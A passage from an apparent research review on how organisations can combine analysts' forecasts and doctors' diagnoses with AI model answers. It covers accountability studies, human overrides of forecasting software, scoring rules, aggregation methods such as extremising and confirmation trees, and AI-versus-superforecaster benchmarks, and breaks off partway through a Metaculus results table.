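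People may have to answer for how they reached a judgement (*process accountability*) or for whether it was right (*outcome accountability*). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that most laboratory studies favour process accountability, which in some of them produced better-calibrated probabilities and more thorough searches for information. But participants in those studies usually didn't know what their evaluators considered good reasoning, so the safest strategy was to think of every likely objection. Employees generally know what their managers want to hear, so Patil and colleagues warn that employees may follow approved procedures as a ritual and use them to excuse poor results.

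An analyst who knows their manager is enthusiastic about AI might accept the model's points because rejecting them is awkward to explain. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) distinguishes changes in what intelligence analysts say they think from changes in how they actually think. Requiring written reasons could easily change only what analysts say they think.

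Analysts write the record after committing to an unaided estimate, so there is also a risk that they will use it to defend that estimate. The wording of the request may reduce this risk. Patil and colleagues contrast "justify/defend your views" with "help us to understand why you see things as you do". The second wording fits a reason record better, because the coordinator wants to know why a point failed to persuade the analyst.

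The best test in forecasting is a ten-month tournament on geopolitical questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned 1,850 people to be judged on their accuracy, reasoning or both. Half of the reasoning score came from other forecasters' ratings of written justifications, and half from activity, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they included.

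| What forecasters were judged on | Brier score of the group's mean forecast | Readings of a justification that led the reader to update |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.330 | 10.6% |

These Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so on a yes-or-no question the gap between the top and bottom rows is about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale used in the earlier examples. People held accountable only for their reasoning produced the least accurate group forecasts and the most persuasive justifications. Readers who updated their forecasts improved them 85% of the time, and the average improvement was similar whichever group had written the justification.

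The differences were smaller among individual forecasters. Those judged on both criteria were about as accurate as those judged on accuracy alone, and those judged on reasoning alone fell behind mainly on questions from later in the season. This suggests an organisation can ask for written reasons without losing much accuracy, as long as it also scores the forecasts. The result doesn't show that writing reasons helps, because people in every group could write justifications. A separate group that was not held accountable did much worse than a comparison group judged on accuracy (0.41 against 0.28), but it also had no training or feedback, and Chang and colleagues say the two groups were not well matched.

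Accountability may matter most when the person and the model disagree. Liu and Wu tested this with 96 doctors in four groups of 24 in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026). For each of ten written cases, the doctors made a diagnosis, saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and rationale, and could revise their own if the two differed. The groups received different statements about how doctors and the AI's developers shared responsibility.

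| Responsibility statement | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0.15 |
| Doctor fully responsible | 60% | 0.19 |
| Responsibility shared equally | 50% | 0.38 |
| Reminder of responsibility when doctor and AI disagreed | 72% | 0.04 |

Telling doctors that they were fully responsible made almost no difference. The reminder at the moment of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points compared with no statement (95% CI 4.3 to 20.7).

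The comparison with shared responsibility is more informative. Doctors in those two groups began with similar accuracy and changed their answers about equally often, but one group's final accuracy was 22 points higher. The reminder therefore seems to have affected which answers doctors changed more than how many they changed. The confidence measure is less informative. Its values are too low to be averages over single cases, so it probably compares each doctor's average confidence with their share of correct answers. A doctor could score well on it while being equally confident about right and wrong diagnoses.

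The size of these effects is uncertain because the groups were small, with 24 doctors each, and mistakes had no realistic consequences. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the doctors felt, and the reminder may have worked just by making them look again. The doctors also did not have to write down their reasons. Still, the result supports asking analysts for the record at each point of disagreement, instead of having them sign a general statement of responsibility at the start.

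### What companies' overrides show

Companies have recorded far more overrides than any laboratory. For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected over 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. Staff adjustments to the forecasts improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction.

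*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) gives more detail on the same four companies: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. The food company's staff changed 91% of the software's forecasts. At the three companies other than the retailer, changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. If staff had made only their downward changes, the reduction would have been more than 20 points. Over a third of upward changes went in the wrong direction, probably because staff were too optimistic about promotions and price cuts.

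Fildes and Goodwin think large changes did better because people need good information before they risk a conspicuous mistake. Forecasters often made small changes to hedge on a doubtful rumour, or to show that they were still doing their job. An analyst who moves an estimate two points for each of the model's objections, out of politeness, would be doing something similar. Requiring reasons only for large changes would be a mistake, because it would make the least useful changes the easiest to make. Banning small changes could also backfire, as it did in the students' experiment.

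Later results are no better. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that staff's changes to the software's forecasts typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. They found little evidence that staff made good use of relevant information the software lacked. Staff seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. This matters for the reason record because having information the model lacks is the best reason to override it, and probably one that people will often give.

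These figures show which kinds of change tend to help, but not whether written reasons would have improved the changes. *Against Your Better Judgment*, which combines four case studies with a survey of 149 forecasters, concludes that many organisations would forecast better if managers justified changes in writing and somebody assessed the results. Fildes and Goodwin report that 69% of companies in the survey claimed to record the reasons for changes, but none of the companies they observed did so effectively.

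Poor records can also make scoring impossible. SAS's *The difficult step in effecting forecasting process change (1 of 2)* (2020) recounts that Fildes and Goodwin had great difficulty judging whether overrides had helped at one drug company because nobody had kept the software's original forecasts. Even complete numbers can mislead. The retailer's upward changes seemed to raise the average error from 32% to 65%, but its staff were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, not the most likely demand. A record therefore needs to include the original figures and state exactly what they refer to.

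Hospitals have similar data, since many prescribing systems ask doctors for a reason when they override a drug alert. Counting those reasons would show what doctors tend to write. Judging whether the overrides were good decisions would also require the patients' outcomes and, for comparison, cases in which doctors followed the alert.

### A short record and how to score it

Analyst E's record for the drug approval in the first section might look like this. E has seen the model's criticism but not its blind answer.

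| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the regulator approve the drug by 31 December? |
| Unaided estimate | 70% |
| Point 1 | The regulator has missed several recent deadlines |
| Decision and reason | Accepted. The dates on the regulator's website confirm it |
| Estimate after point 1 | 55% |
| Point 2 | An outside panel voted against a similar drug |
| Decision and reason | Rejected. That drug had a safety problem that this one lacks |
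| Estimate if E had accepted point 2 | 45% |
| Revised estimate | 55% |
| Coordinator adds later | Blind model answer, outcome, and whether each factual claim was true |

Nobody can score E's rejection of point 2 without the estimate E would have given after accepting it, just as nobody can score an override without the software's original forecast.

Scoring is simplest when questions have definite answers, as in diagnosis. Suppose a doctor's first answer differs from the model's blind answer in 40 cases, and the doctor then sees the model's answers.

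| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor switched to the model's answer | 12 | 4 |
| Doctor kept the first answer | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 24 | 16 |

The hit rate is 12/24, or 50%, and the false alarm rate is 4/16, or 25%. This gives a d′ of 0.67 and a c of 0.34, so the doctor can tell good advice from bad somewhat and tends to keep the first answer.

Forty cases are too few to establish that the doctor has any discrimination, because the 95% confidence interval for the 25-point difference between the rates runs from about −4 to 54 points. An organisation would need about 110 disagreements for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, and about 310 for the 14-point difference in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets. If people and the model disagree on 35% of questions, it would take roughly 900 questions to produce 310 disagreements. Few individuals answer that many,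 so it is usually better to score a team or a type of reason than one person.

The share of overrides that turned out well is a simpler measure, but it depends heavily on how good the model is. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants overrode an AI system's advice in 30.5% of trials. About two-thirds of these overrides (20.8% of all trials) were mistakes, because the advice was correct. The published figures imply that the advice was right about 75% of the time, so participants overrode roughly 28% of correct advice and 39% of wrong advice. They had a slight ability to tell the two apart, but most overrides were still mistakes because there was so much more correct advice to override.

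Probability forecasts need a different method, because a single outcome cannot show whether a revision was wise. The coordinator should average the changes in Brier score over many questions. If accepted points improved the score and rejected points would have worsened it, the analyst is choosing well.

Points about the same question should not count as separate evidence. Both of the model's points were reasons for a lower probability, so the regulator's decision will make them both look right or both look wrong. Ten objections to one forecast provide little more information about the analyst's judgement than one objection.

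Factual claims can be scored sooner. A colleague can check the same week whether the regulator missed those deadlines, without waiting for its next decision. Over time, these checks give each analyst a hit rate for accepting true claims and a false alarm rate for accepting false ones. The two rates reveal analysts who accept whatever the model produces, but they don't show whether a true claim justified a 15-point change.

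### Excuses and box-ticking

People can find a reason for almost anything, so an analyst who has already decided to keep an estimate of 70% will have no trouble finding something wrong with an objection. Fildes and Goodwin describe forecasters who said sales had risen because customers were stocking up before a price increase, and that the same thing hadn't happened the year before because interest rates were high. They also retell a story from Taleb about a news channel in December 2003, which attributed a rise in US Treasury bond prices to the capture of Saddam Hussein, then gave the same explanation when prices fell half an hour later.

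Requiring longer reasons is unlikely to help. Tao and colleagues mention instructors in Australia who require 50 to 75 words for every decision about an AI output. Under that rule, an analyst with ten points to answer would have to write at least 500 words, and might well ask a language model to write them.

Outcomes are a better test because they don't depend on whether the reason was sincere. Suppose the students in the 2011 experiment had written "promotion" or "rumour" beside each change. Changes marked "promotion" would have improved the forecast 83% of the time and those marked "rumour" 30% of the time. A manager could have concluded that rumours were a poor reason for changing a forecast.

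To do the same with a language model's points, a coordinator needs a few standard categories next to the free text, such as "the model has a fact wrong", "the comparison does not fit", "I have information the model lacks" and "already in my estimate". If rejections marked "I have information the model lacks" regularly turn out badly, analysts are overrating what they know.

Staff may start choosing whichever category has the best record, so the coordinator should check a sample of entries against the facts. The categories also can't help with a decision an organisation makes once a decade, because there will never be enough outcomes to score. For such decisions, a colleague can check only the facts and logic of the written reason, and a well-written excuse may pass.

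## Reanalyses and group experiments on combining several people's judgements

A coordinator can use a fixed rule to combine several people's estimates with a model's answer, without showing anyone that answer. Several studies suggest that this works better than letting each person see the model's answer and decide how to use it. This is some evidence against a procedure in which a model challenges people's judgements in the second stage.

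### Ten datasets and a second person

The largest comparison is the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues that supplied the switching rates in the theory section. It covers more than 41,000 yes-or-no decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. Its ten datasets come from studies of skin cancer, colonoscopy, rearrest, deepfake videos, news headlines and online reviews. Each dataset contains answers people gave alone and answers people gave after seeing an AI system's answer.

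Berger and colleagues simulated the hybrid confirmation trees from existing answers, so nobody in these studies took part in one. For each case, they combined the AI system's answer with those of every pair of people who had judged the case unaided, and the second person's answer settled any disagreement between the first person and the system. They averaged the accuracy over all pairs and compared it with that of people who had seen the system's answer.

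The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled advantage was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The individual intervals for four of the datasets include zero, so the pooled figure is better evidence than the tree's lead in all ten. The tree needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases.

When the AI system was right, the tree did 10.4 points better than people with advice, but when the system was wrong, the tree did 11.9 points worse. The system was right 77% of the time, so the tree did better on average. If both differences stayed the same, the tree would still do better on average whenever the system was right in more than about 53% of cases. However, people with advice caught more of the system's mistakes than the tree did, which matters to an organisation that mainly fears an occasional bad mistake.

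The tree's advantage over advice also depends on how accurate the second person is. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, Berger and colleagues sorted them into thirds by their unaided accuracy. When the second person came from the top third, the tree did 17 points better than advice for the weakest first judges and 5.6 points better for the strongest. When the second person came from the bottom third, the tree did 1 to 3 points worse. This is a good reason for having senior staff settle disagreements. But some of the 17 points is probably luck, because people were ranked on the same answers used to simulate the trees.

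A real second person would also know that they see only disputed cases. They might take more care or try to guess which answer came from the machine, and the simulation cannot show which of these they would do.

Berger and colleagues included forecasting in their companion paper, which compared the tree with a majority vote of three people. The tree was 10.4 points more accurate on 52 questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a contest between people and statistical models, and 4.5 points more accurate on 422 ForecastBench questions. It also outperformed votes by 15 people in all six of that paper's datasets. The forecasters were mostly recruited online. None of them had seen the model's forecasts, so these data cannot show whether the tree forecasts better than people who are given the model's forecasts as advice.

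### Should people see the model's answer at all?

In the ten datasets, people who could weigh the AI system's answer did worse than a rule that didn't require them to. If forecasting works the same way, showing analysts the model's answer lowers accuracy, and the coordinator would do better to collect only unaided estimates and a blind model answer.

One possible defence is that people would use advice better if it came with reasons instead of as a bare answer. Berger and colleagues tested this in four of the datasets, which included 16 conditions with some kind of explanation, such as highlighting the words that had influenced the system. The tree was more accurate in 11 conditions, about equal in two and less accurate in three.

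That count overstates the tree's advantage. In three of its 11 wins, people saw the explanation without the system's answer. In the 13 conditions where people saw both, the 95% interval excludes zero only three times. One of those results, from a study of dermatologists, favours the tree, and the other two favour advice.

Both results in favour of advice come from a task in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 51% of the time, and the AI system 87%. When people saw only the system's answer, they were 6.6 points less accurate than the tree. When they also read how accurate the system was, they were 6.0 points more accurate than the tree. Telling people the system's track record seems to have improved their accuracy relative to the tree by nearly 13 points. An organisation that shows its analysts the model's answers should also show them the model's past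 scores.

The best reply to the challenge is that these systems added no new facts. Each system gave a verdict on the same image or review that the person saw. But a model's criticism of a forecast can point out a missed deadline or a misread question. In the reef study, discussion led one participant to correct an estimate by a factor of 100. Averaging would have left most of that error in the group's answer.

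This reply supports showing people criticism much more than it supports showing them the model's number, which the coordinator can add later. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to advice, because people put extra work into the tree. Any trial of the four-stage procedure should therefore include a group, matched for total hours of work, whose unaided estimates the coordinator simply combines with a blind model answer.

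### When AI makes people's errors less alike

Two field experiments found that a shared model can make people's errors less alike, contrary to the assumption in the theory section's example. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, studied 576 master's students in medical sciences at a Chinese teaching hospital, none of whom had experience of reading scans. After a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, the students judged whether the growths in 30 chest scans were cancerous.

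An AI system marked each growth and gave a probability of cancer. It was right on 25 of the 30 scans. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned students to see its output during the workshop, while judging the scans, at both times or at neither.

He and colleagues measured shared mistakes in two ways. For the *shared error index*, they counted how many others in the same group had made each of a student's mistakes. They averaged these counts over the student's mistakes, and then over the group. If a student was wrong on two scans, and five others made the first mistake and six made the second, the student would score 5.5.

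The index was 47.2 in the group that never saw the AI output, where each student could share a mistake with up to 83 others. It was 25.7 in the group that saw the output only while judging, and 21.2 in the group that saw it both times. Some of this fall occurs because people who make fewer mistakes have fewer to share. If mistakes had fallen on scans at random, the three figures would have been about 27, 21 and 16. The excess over chance therefore fell from about 21 to about 5, so using the AI system did spread the mistakes out.

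The second measure, the *dependence penalty*, is the accuracy a committee loses because its members make the same mistakes. He and colleagues drew random committees of three from each group and took the majority answer. They compared this with the accuracy that independent errors would give. For members with error rates q₁, q₂ and q₃, that is

1 − (q₁q₂ + q₁q₃ + q₂q₃ − 2q₁q₂q₃)

Three students who are each right 68% of the time would reach 76%. The actual committees reached 70%, a penalty of 6 points.

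| When students saw the AI output | One student | Committee of three | Committee if errors were independent | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | | | |
| Never | 68% | 70% | 76% | 6 |
| While judging | 75% | 83% | 85% | 2 |
| In training | 71% | 73% | 80% | 7 |
| Both | 81% | 89% | 91% | 2 |
| *Second experiment, last 15 scans, judged without AI* | | | | |
| Never | 78% | 82% | 87% | 5 |
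| During the first 15 scans | 88% | 93% | 96% | 3 |
| In training, with less detail | 82% | 86% | 92% | 6 |

In the first experiment, a committee was only 2 points better than a single student in the group without AI, but 8 points better in the groups that used AI while judging. He and colleagues suggest that using the system on real cases helped students refine their own private rules.

The figures also suggest a simpler reason. Beginners shared a strong tendency to overdiagnose cancer. Without AI, committees called 42% of harmless growths cancerous, and this fell to 13% when students used the system while judging. The system reduced this shared error and added few new ones, because it was wrong on only five scans, and even on those students disagreed with it about two-thirds of the time.

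Students who saw the AI output only in training all learned the same lesson from the same ten cases, then had to apply it without further help. Their committees raised fewer false alarms (30%) but missed more cancers (23% instead of 18%). The students may have replaced part of one shared bias with another.

However, the evidence that training alone raises the penalty is weak, because the difference is only one point. The researchers' significance tests cannot show whether another 30 scans would give the same result, because they compare thousands of simulated committees. The shared error index fell slightly in this group. For the second experiment, the paper's text gives the penalty without AI as 6 points rather than 5, which would equal the penalty after training.

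Language models may have a different effect. Berger and colleagues cite experiments by Doshi and Hauser (2024) and by Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in which people who used a language model for creative writing or brainstorming produced more similar ideas. He and colleagues point out that people can copy a chatbot's text, whereas their students had to look at a scan and weigh a probability against what they saw.

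People's ideas can also become more similar without their errors doing so. If five analysts all learn the regulator's true approval rate, their reasoning becomes more alike and their forecasts improve. A model's challenge is closer to a chatbot's text than to a probability shown beside a scan, so it could make experts' errors more or less correlated. Experts also make fewer beginners' mistakes for a model to remove. A coordinator who keeps both the unaided and the revised estimates can find out which happened by comparing how strongly the errors in each set correlate once the outcomes are known.

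### Groups of people and models

The broadest evidence on groups that mix people and AI models comes from medical diagnosis. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined diagnoses from doctors and language models on over 2,000 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than single doctors, single models, and groups of only doctors or only models. According to UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, the doctors' data consisted of about 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses that they had submitted to an online platform.

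The tasks were more realistic than yes-or-no classification, because a doctor could name any disease. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* says the advantage was clearest on open-ended questions of this kind. But these groups, too, were simulated, and their members never met or saw one another's answers. The study is therefore good evidence for adding a model to a group of people, but it didn't test whether the model should talk to them before they answer.

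A coordinator can also weight each answer by its confidence. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tried this with 171 neuroscience experts and three versions of Llama 2, an older language model from Meta. Each test case paired a study's real abstract with a version containing altered results, and the task was to pick the real one. The experts gave 503 answers on 100 cases and rated their confidence in each answer.

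The method turns each answer into a signed number. Its size is the member's confidence, and its sign is positive for the first option and negative for the second. For one person and one model,

probability of the first option = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁ × person + b₂ × model))

The weights b₀, b₁ and b₂ come from past cases with known answers. Suppose that b₀ is 0, b₁ is 0.02 and b₂ is 0.03. If the person picks the first option with a confidence of 80 and the model picks the second with a confidence of 30, the sum is 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.7. This gives the first option a probability of 67%.

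Llama 2 was slightly more accurate than the experts, yet adding an expert improved all seven possible teams of models. Yáñez and colleagues say this requires two conditions: members must be right more often when they are more confident, and they must find different cases hard. The second condition held partly because the models' difficulties were more similar to one another's than to the experts'.

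The researchers chose models that were not far ahead of people, and warned that the benefit could disappear as models improve. The result is therefore a poor guide to what an expert adds to a current model. The method remains more useful because it doesn't require anyone to judge whether the model is right, and it gives little weight to people whose confidence is only weakly related to their accuracy.

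### What people do with one another's answers

Consulting a model is a form of social influence. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) studied how such influence affects groups. They asked 144 students factual questions with numerical answers, and the students answered each question five times. Between rounds, some saw the group's average, some saw everyone's answers and some saw neither.

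When students saw other people's answers, their own answers moved closer together, but the group's average did not become more accurate. The true value ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers, where an outsider would be less likely to look for it, yet the students became more confident. Five analysts who have all read the same model's number could easily give a coordinator similarly close and confident answers that are no more accurate.

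*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports that groups became more accurate when influence was spread evenly among members, but were more likely to become less accurate when one central member dominated. A model that every analyst consults is in that central position, so its accuracy matters far more than any one analyst's.

Delphi limits dominance by keeping answers anonymous, and its record is fairly good. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews experiments on the method. Compared with the averaged answers of people who had not interacted, Delphi groups were more accurate in 12 comparisons, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Most of these experiments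 were small and used students, and the counts don't measure how large the differences in accuracy were.

Delphi works if the people who know least change their estimates most, because the average then shifts towards those who know more. Criticism from an AI model likewise helps a group most when analysts with poor reasons revise their judgements and analysts with good reasons keep theirs.

The feedback people see between rounds seems to affect this. An earlier experiment by Rowe and Wright (1996) compared giving panellists statistics with giving them other people's reasons. Those who read reasons changed their forecasts less often, but their changes tended to be improvements. This modestly supports showing analysts the model's arguments while withholding its numerical estimate.

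Evidence for the IDEA protocol is weaker than its growing use suggests. In the reef study, discussion improved the groups' means only 52% of the time. In the replicability study mentioned in the first section, five groups of five people judged 25 research claims and correctly predicted 84% of the replication results. People who gave a wider range of reasons were more accurate. The study shows that the protocol can produce good answers, but it doesn't show whether discussion improves them, because every group had a discussion.

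### Rules for combining probabilities

The mean is the usual starting point. Its Brier score equals the average of the individual scores minus the variance of the forecasts. In the drug example, the unaided estimates of 30%, 40%, 45%, 60% and 70% have a variance of 0.020, so their mean will score 0.020 better than the analysts do on average, whatever the regulator decides. The revised estimates have a variance of 0.005, so averaging them gains only a quarter as much. Their mean will beat the unaided mean only if the analysts' own scores improve by more than 0.015 on average.

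The median is safer when someone may have misread the question or typed 7% instead of 70%, and for quantities where estimates can be wrong by a factor of a hundred. But it does not depend on how far away the other estimates are, so an analyst with inside knowledge who moves from 60% to 95% may not change the median at all.

Weighting by track record gives better forecasters more say, but it needs many scored questions per person, because a few lucky forecasts can otherwise give someone a large weight. Berger and colleagues note in their companion paper that simple unweighted voting is surprisingly hard to beat for this reason. As a substitute for a track record, they describe giving more weight to people whose answers resemble other people's, because accurate judges tend to agree. This method becomes unreliable once everybody has consulted the same model, because the analyst who copies it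 most closely may look like the best judge.

*Extremising* means pushing a combined forecast away from 50%. For a combined forecast p and a factor a greater than 1,

extremised forecast = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

With p = 0.70 and a = 2, this is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) develops a similar rule with a single adjustable factor. The rule outperformed several common ways of combining forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events.

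People extremise averaged forecasts because each forecaster usually knows only part of the evidence. Suppose an event starts with even odds, and five analysts each find an independent clue that would justify a forecast of 70% by itself. Each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3. Someone who knew all five would have odds of about 69 to 1, or 98.6%, but the mean of the five forecasts is 70%. If all five analysts had found the same clue, 70% would be right.

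Most real groups are somewhere between these two cases. Under textbook assumptions (even starting odds, equally good evidence and normally distributed noise), the right factor by which to multiply the average log-odds is the effective number of independent people from the theory section. Suppose five people all say 70%. If the correlation r between the noise in different people's evidence is 0.2, the factor is 2.8 and the forecast is 91%. If r is 0.6, the factor is 1.5 and the forecast is 78%.

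Extremising is therefore less justified when everyone consulted the same model. Five revised estimates of 70% may look independent even when most of them rest on one paragraph that all five analysts read. If 70% was right, pushing it to 84% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.02, more than many of the gains discussed in earlier sections. A coordinator should fit the extremising factor to past *revised* estimates, since one fitted to unaided estimates will probably be too large. Without such data, it is safer not to extremise.

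Extremising away from 50% can also move a forecast in the wrong direction when the base rate isn't 50%. If the regulator approves 80% of similar drugs on time, a group forecast of 70% means that the analysts found evidence against approval, but extremising away from 50% would raise it to 84%. Doubling its log-odds distance from the base rate instead would lower it to 58%. The base rates that analysts write down in their unaided estimates can also be used for this adjustment.

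### How to avoid counting the model twice

If analysts have moved towards the model's answer and the coordinator then adds that answer as one more estimate, it counts twice. If n analysts have moved an average fraction w of the way, the model's total weight becomes (nw + 1)/(n + 1).

The table applies several rules to the drug example, in which all five analysts had seen the model's answer of 40%. The last column shows how far each result moves from the unaided mean towards 40%.

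| What the coordinator averages | Group's answer | Weight on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Five unaided estimates | 49% | 0 |
| Five unaided estimates and the blind model answer | 47.5% | 0.17 |
| Five unaided and five revised estimates | 47% | 0.22 |
| Five revised estimates | 45% | 0.44 |
| Five revised estimates and the blind model answer | 44.2% | 0.54 |

In the last row, the model has a weight of 0.54, more than all five analysts together, although nobody decided that it should. That weight would be sensible for a model that is much better than the group, but in the last two rows the weight depends on how persuadable the analysts happened to be.

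Combining people's unaided estimates with one blind model answer lets the coordinator choose how much weight to give the model. It also fits the evidence from simulated trees and mixed groups, all of which kept people's answers separate from the model's. But it discards every correction the model prompted, so if an analyst misread the question, the mistake stays in their estimate.

Revised estimates include those corrections, but they also reflect anchoring and persuasion. The reason record can help to tell the corrections apart from the rest. The coordinator could start from the unaided estimates, accept only revisions that correct a confirmed factual error, such as a misread date or a missed deadline, and keep the others on file. This seems a reasonable default for a new group, although no study has tested it. Analysts might learn to describe every change of mind as a factual correction,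 so a colleague would have to check a sample of the revisions.

Averaging the unaided and revised estimates is a simpler compromise. It halves the model's influence without anyone having to judge the reasons, but it also halves the benefit of real corrections.

Once the coordinator has a few hundred scored questions, they can base the choice on data. A version of the formula from Yáñez and colleagues can treat the unaided mean, the revised mean and the blind model answer as three group members and estimate a weight for each. If the revised mean gets almost no weight, the model challenge adds little beyond what the coordinator could get by averaging the other two. The three inputs will be closely related, so the weights will be unstable at first, and they may need refitting whenever the model changes.

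The coordinator also has to decide whether analysts should use different models. Variety helps more than the high correlation between different models' errors suggests, but in the theory section's example it still leaves the group no better off than using no model. The variance of the group's mean was 0.36 without a model and about 0.41 when all the analysts consulted the same one. It would be about 0.37 if each analyst consulted a different model, assuming the models were equally good and their errors were correlated at 0.77, like those of Spiro's three models.

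Pooling several models' blind answers is another way to use variety. *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) tested this on 200 written medical cases and found that the combined lists of diagnoses were more accurate than individual models' lists. Those models are now old, and newer ones may resemble one another more. A weak model chosen only for variety could reduce accuracy more than its variety improves it. If an organisation has two or three models with similar track records, spreading them among analysts takes little effort. The coordinator should count their pooled answer as one estimate, or slightly more, rather than as two or three.

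The model can also influence an "unaided" estimate without anyone noticing. The analyst may have asked a chatbot about the drug the week before, or read a briefing that a colleague wrote with the same model. If analysts reported on the form what they had read and whether a model helped write it, the coordinator would at least know which estimates are less independent than they look.

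## Forecasting tournaments and reviews: what people add to a strong model

On short-term questions about public events, AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people, so an organisation could use a model's answer without its analysts. The four-stage procedure is worth using only if people's estimates or corrections improve on that answer. Tournaments have compared people with models in some detail, but few studies have scored forecasts that combine the two.

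### The claim of parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench scores AI systems on questions that are still open when they answer, and compares them with superforecasters. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. Tests for a difference from the superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system and 0.14 to 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

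The institute itself notes that those p-values show only that the data cannot distinguish the systems from the superforecasters, not that the two are equally good.

People and systems also answered different questions. The superforecasters forecast once, in July 2024, and the institute adjusts statistically for question difficulty to compare them with systems that answered later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update as they go. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the answer.

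A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 report objected that it compared one model with the median of a crowd. The median of several dozen people already benefits from aggregation, so a model that matches it is probably better than a typical superforecaster working alone. For an organisation with five analysts, the comparison with an individual forecaster may be more relevant.

### What the market price is worth

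Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and forecasters can see the platform's price, or crowd forecast, from ten days before their answers are due. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. A model could score well on these questions by copying the price or crowd forecast.

In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, Dominus (2026) calculated what copying would score. The table uses ForecastBench's index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score) after the adjustment for difficulty, so higher is better.

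| Forecast on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price they saw, unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median both did significantly better (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017), and others had singled them out before Dominus ran the test. Critics are therefore right that nearly all models fail to beat the market, but the best probably do beat it. The superforecasters also saw the price, and their lead over the market is based on only 57 questions.

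The baseline models' results are also a test of combining people with a model, since a market price pools many traders' judgements. Seeing the price improved these models' scores by about 16 points, but they still did worse than the price itself, so they made a good forecast worse. People make the same mistake when they reject a model's correct advice. A stronger system can avoid it, as Cassi's seems to.

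ForecastBench scores from different months are not comparable, because the benchmark rescales them as its pool of questions gets harder. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) put the superforecasters ahead by 80.3 to 75.8 in April. By August this rescaling had lowered their index to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed.

Good Judgment also describes a test in which the *Financial Times* compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The system did about as well as the market, and its written explanations cited market prices. Superforecasters did better than both. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, they put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. That is one correct forecast, and its Brier score is only 0.006 better than that of a market forecast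 of 92%. The system's forecasts were also retrospective. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against such tests because information about the outcome can leak into them, although a leak here would have favoured the AI.

### Metaculus's professionals and bots

Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison, in which people and AI systems answer the same live questions. Its spring 2026 tournament, described in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, had 99 shared questions, such as what the average American petrol price would be in April. The human team was ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their records. The bot team was the ten best of 173 bots, as judged on other questions. Each team's forecast was usually the median of its members' forecasts.

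For each question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened / Pro team's probability for what happened)

A negative score means that the Pros did better. The last column below converts each average into a more familiar form.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent when Pros gave the outcome 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
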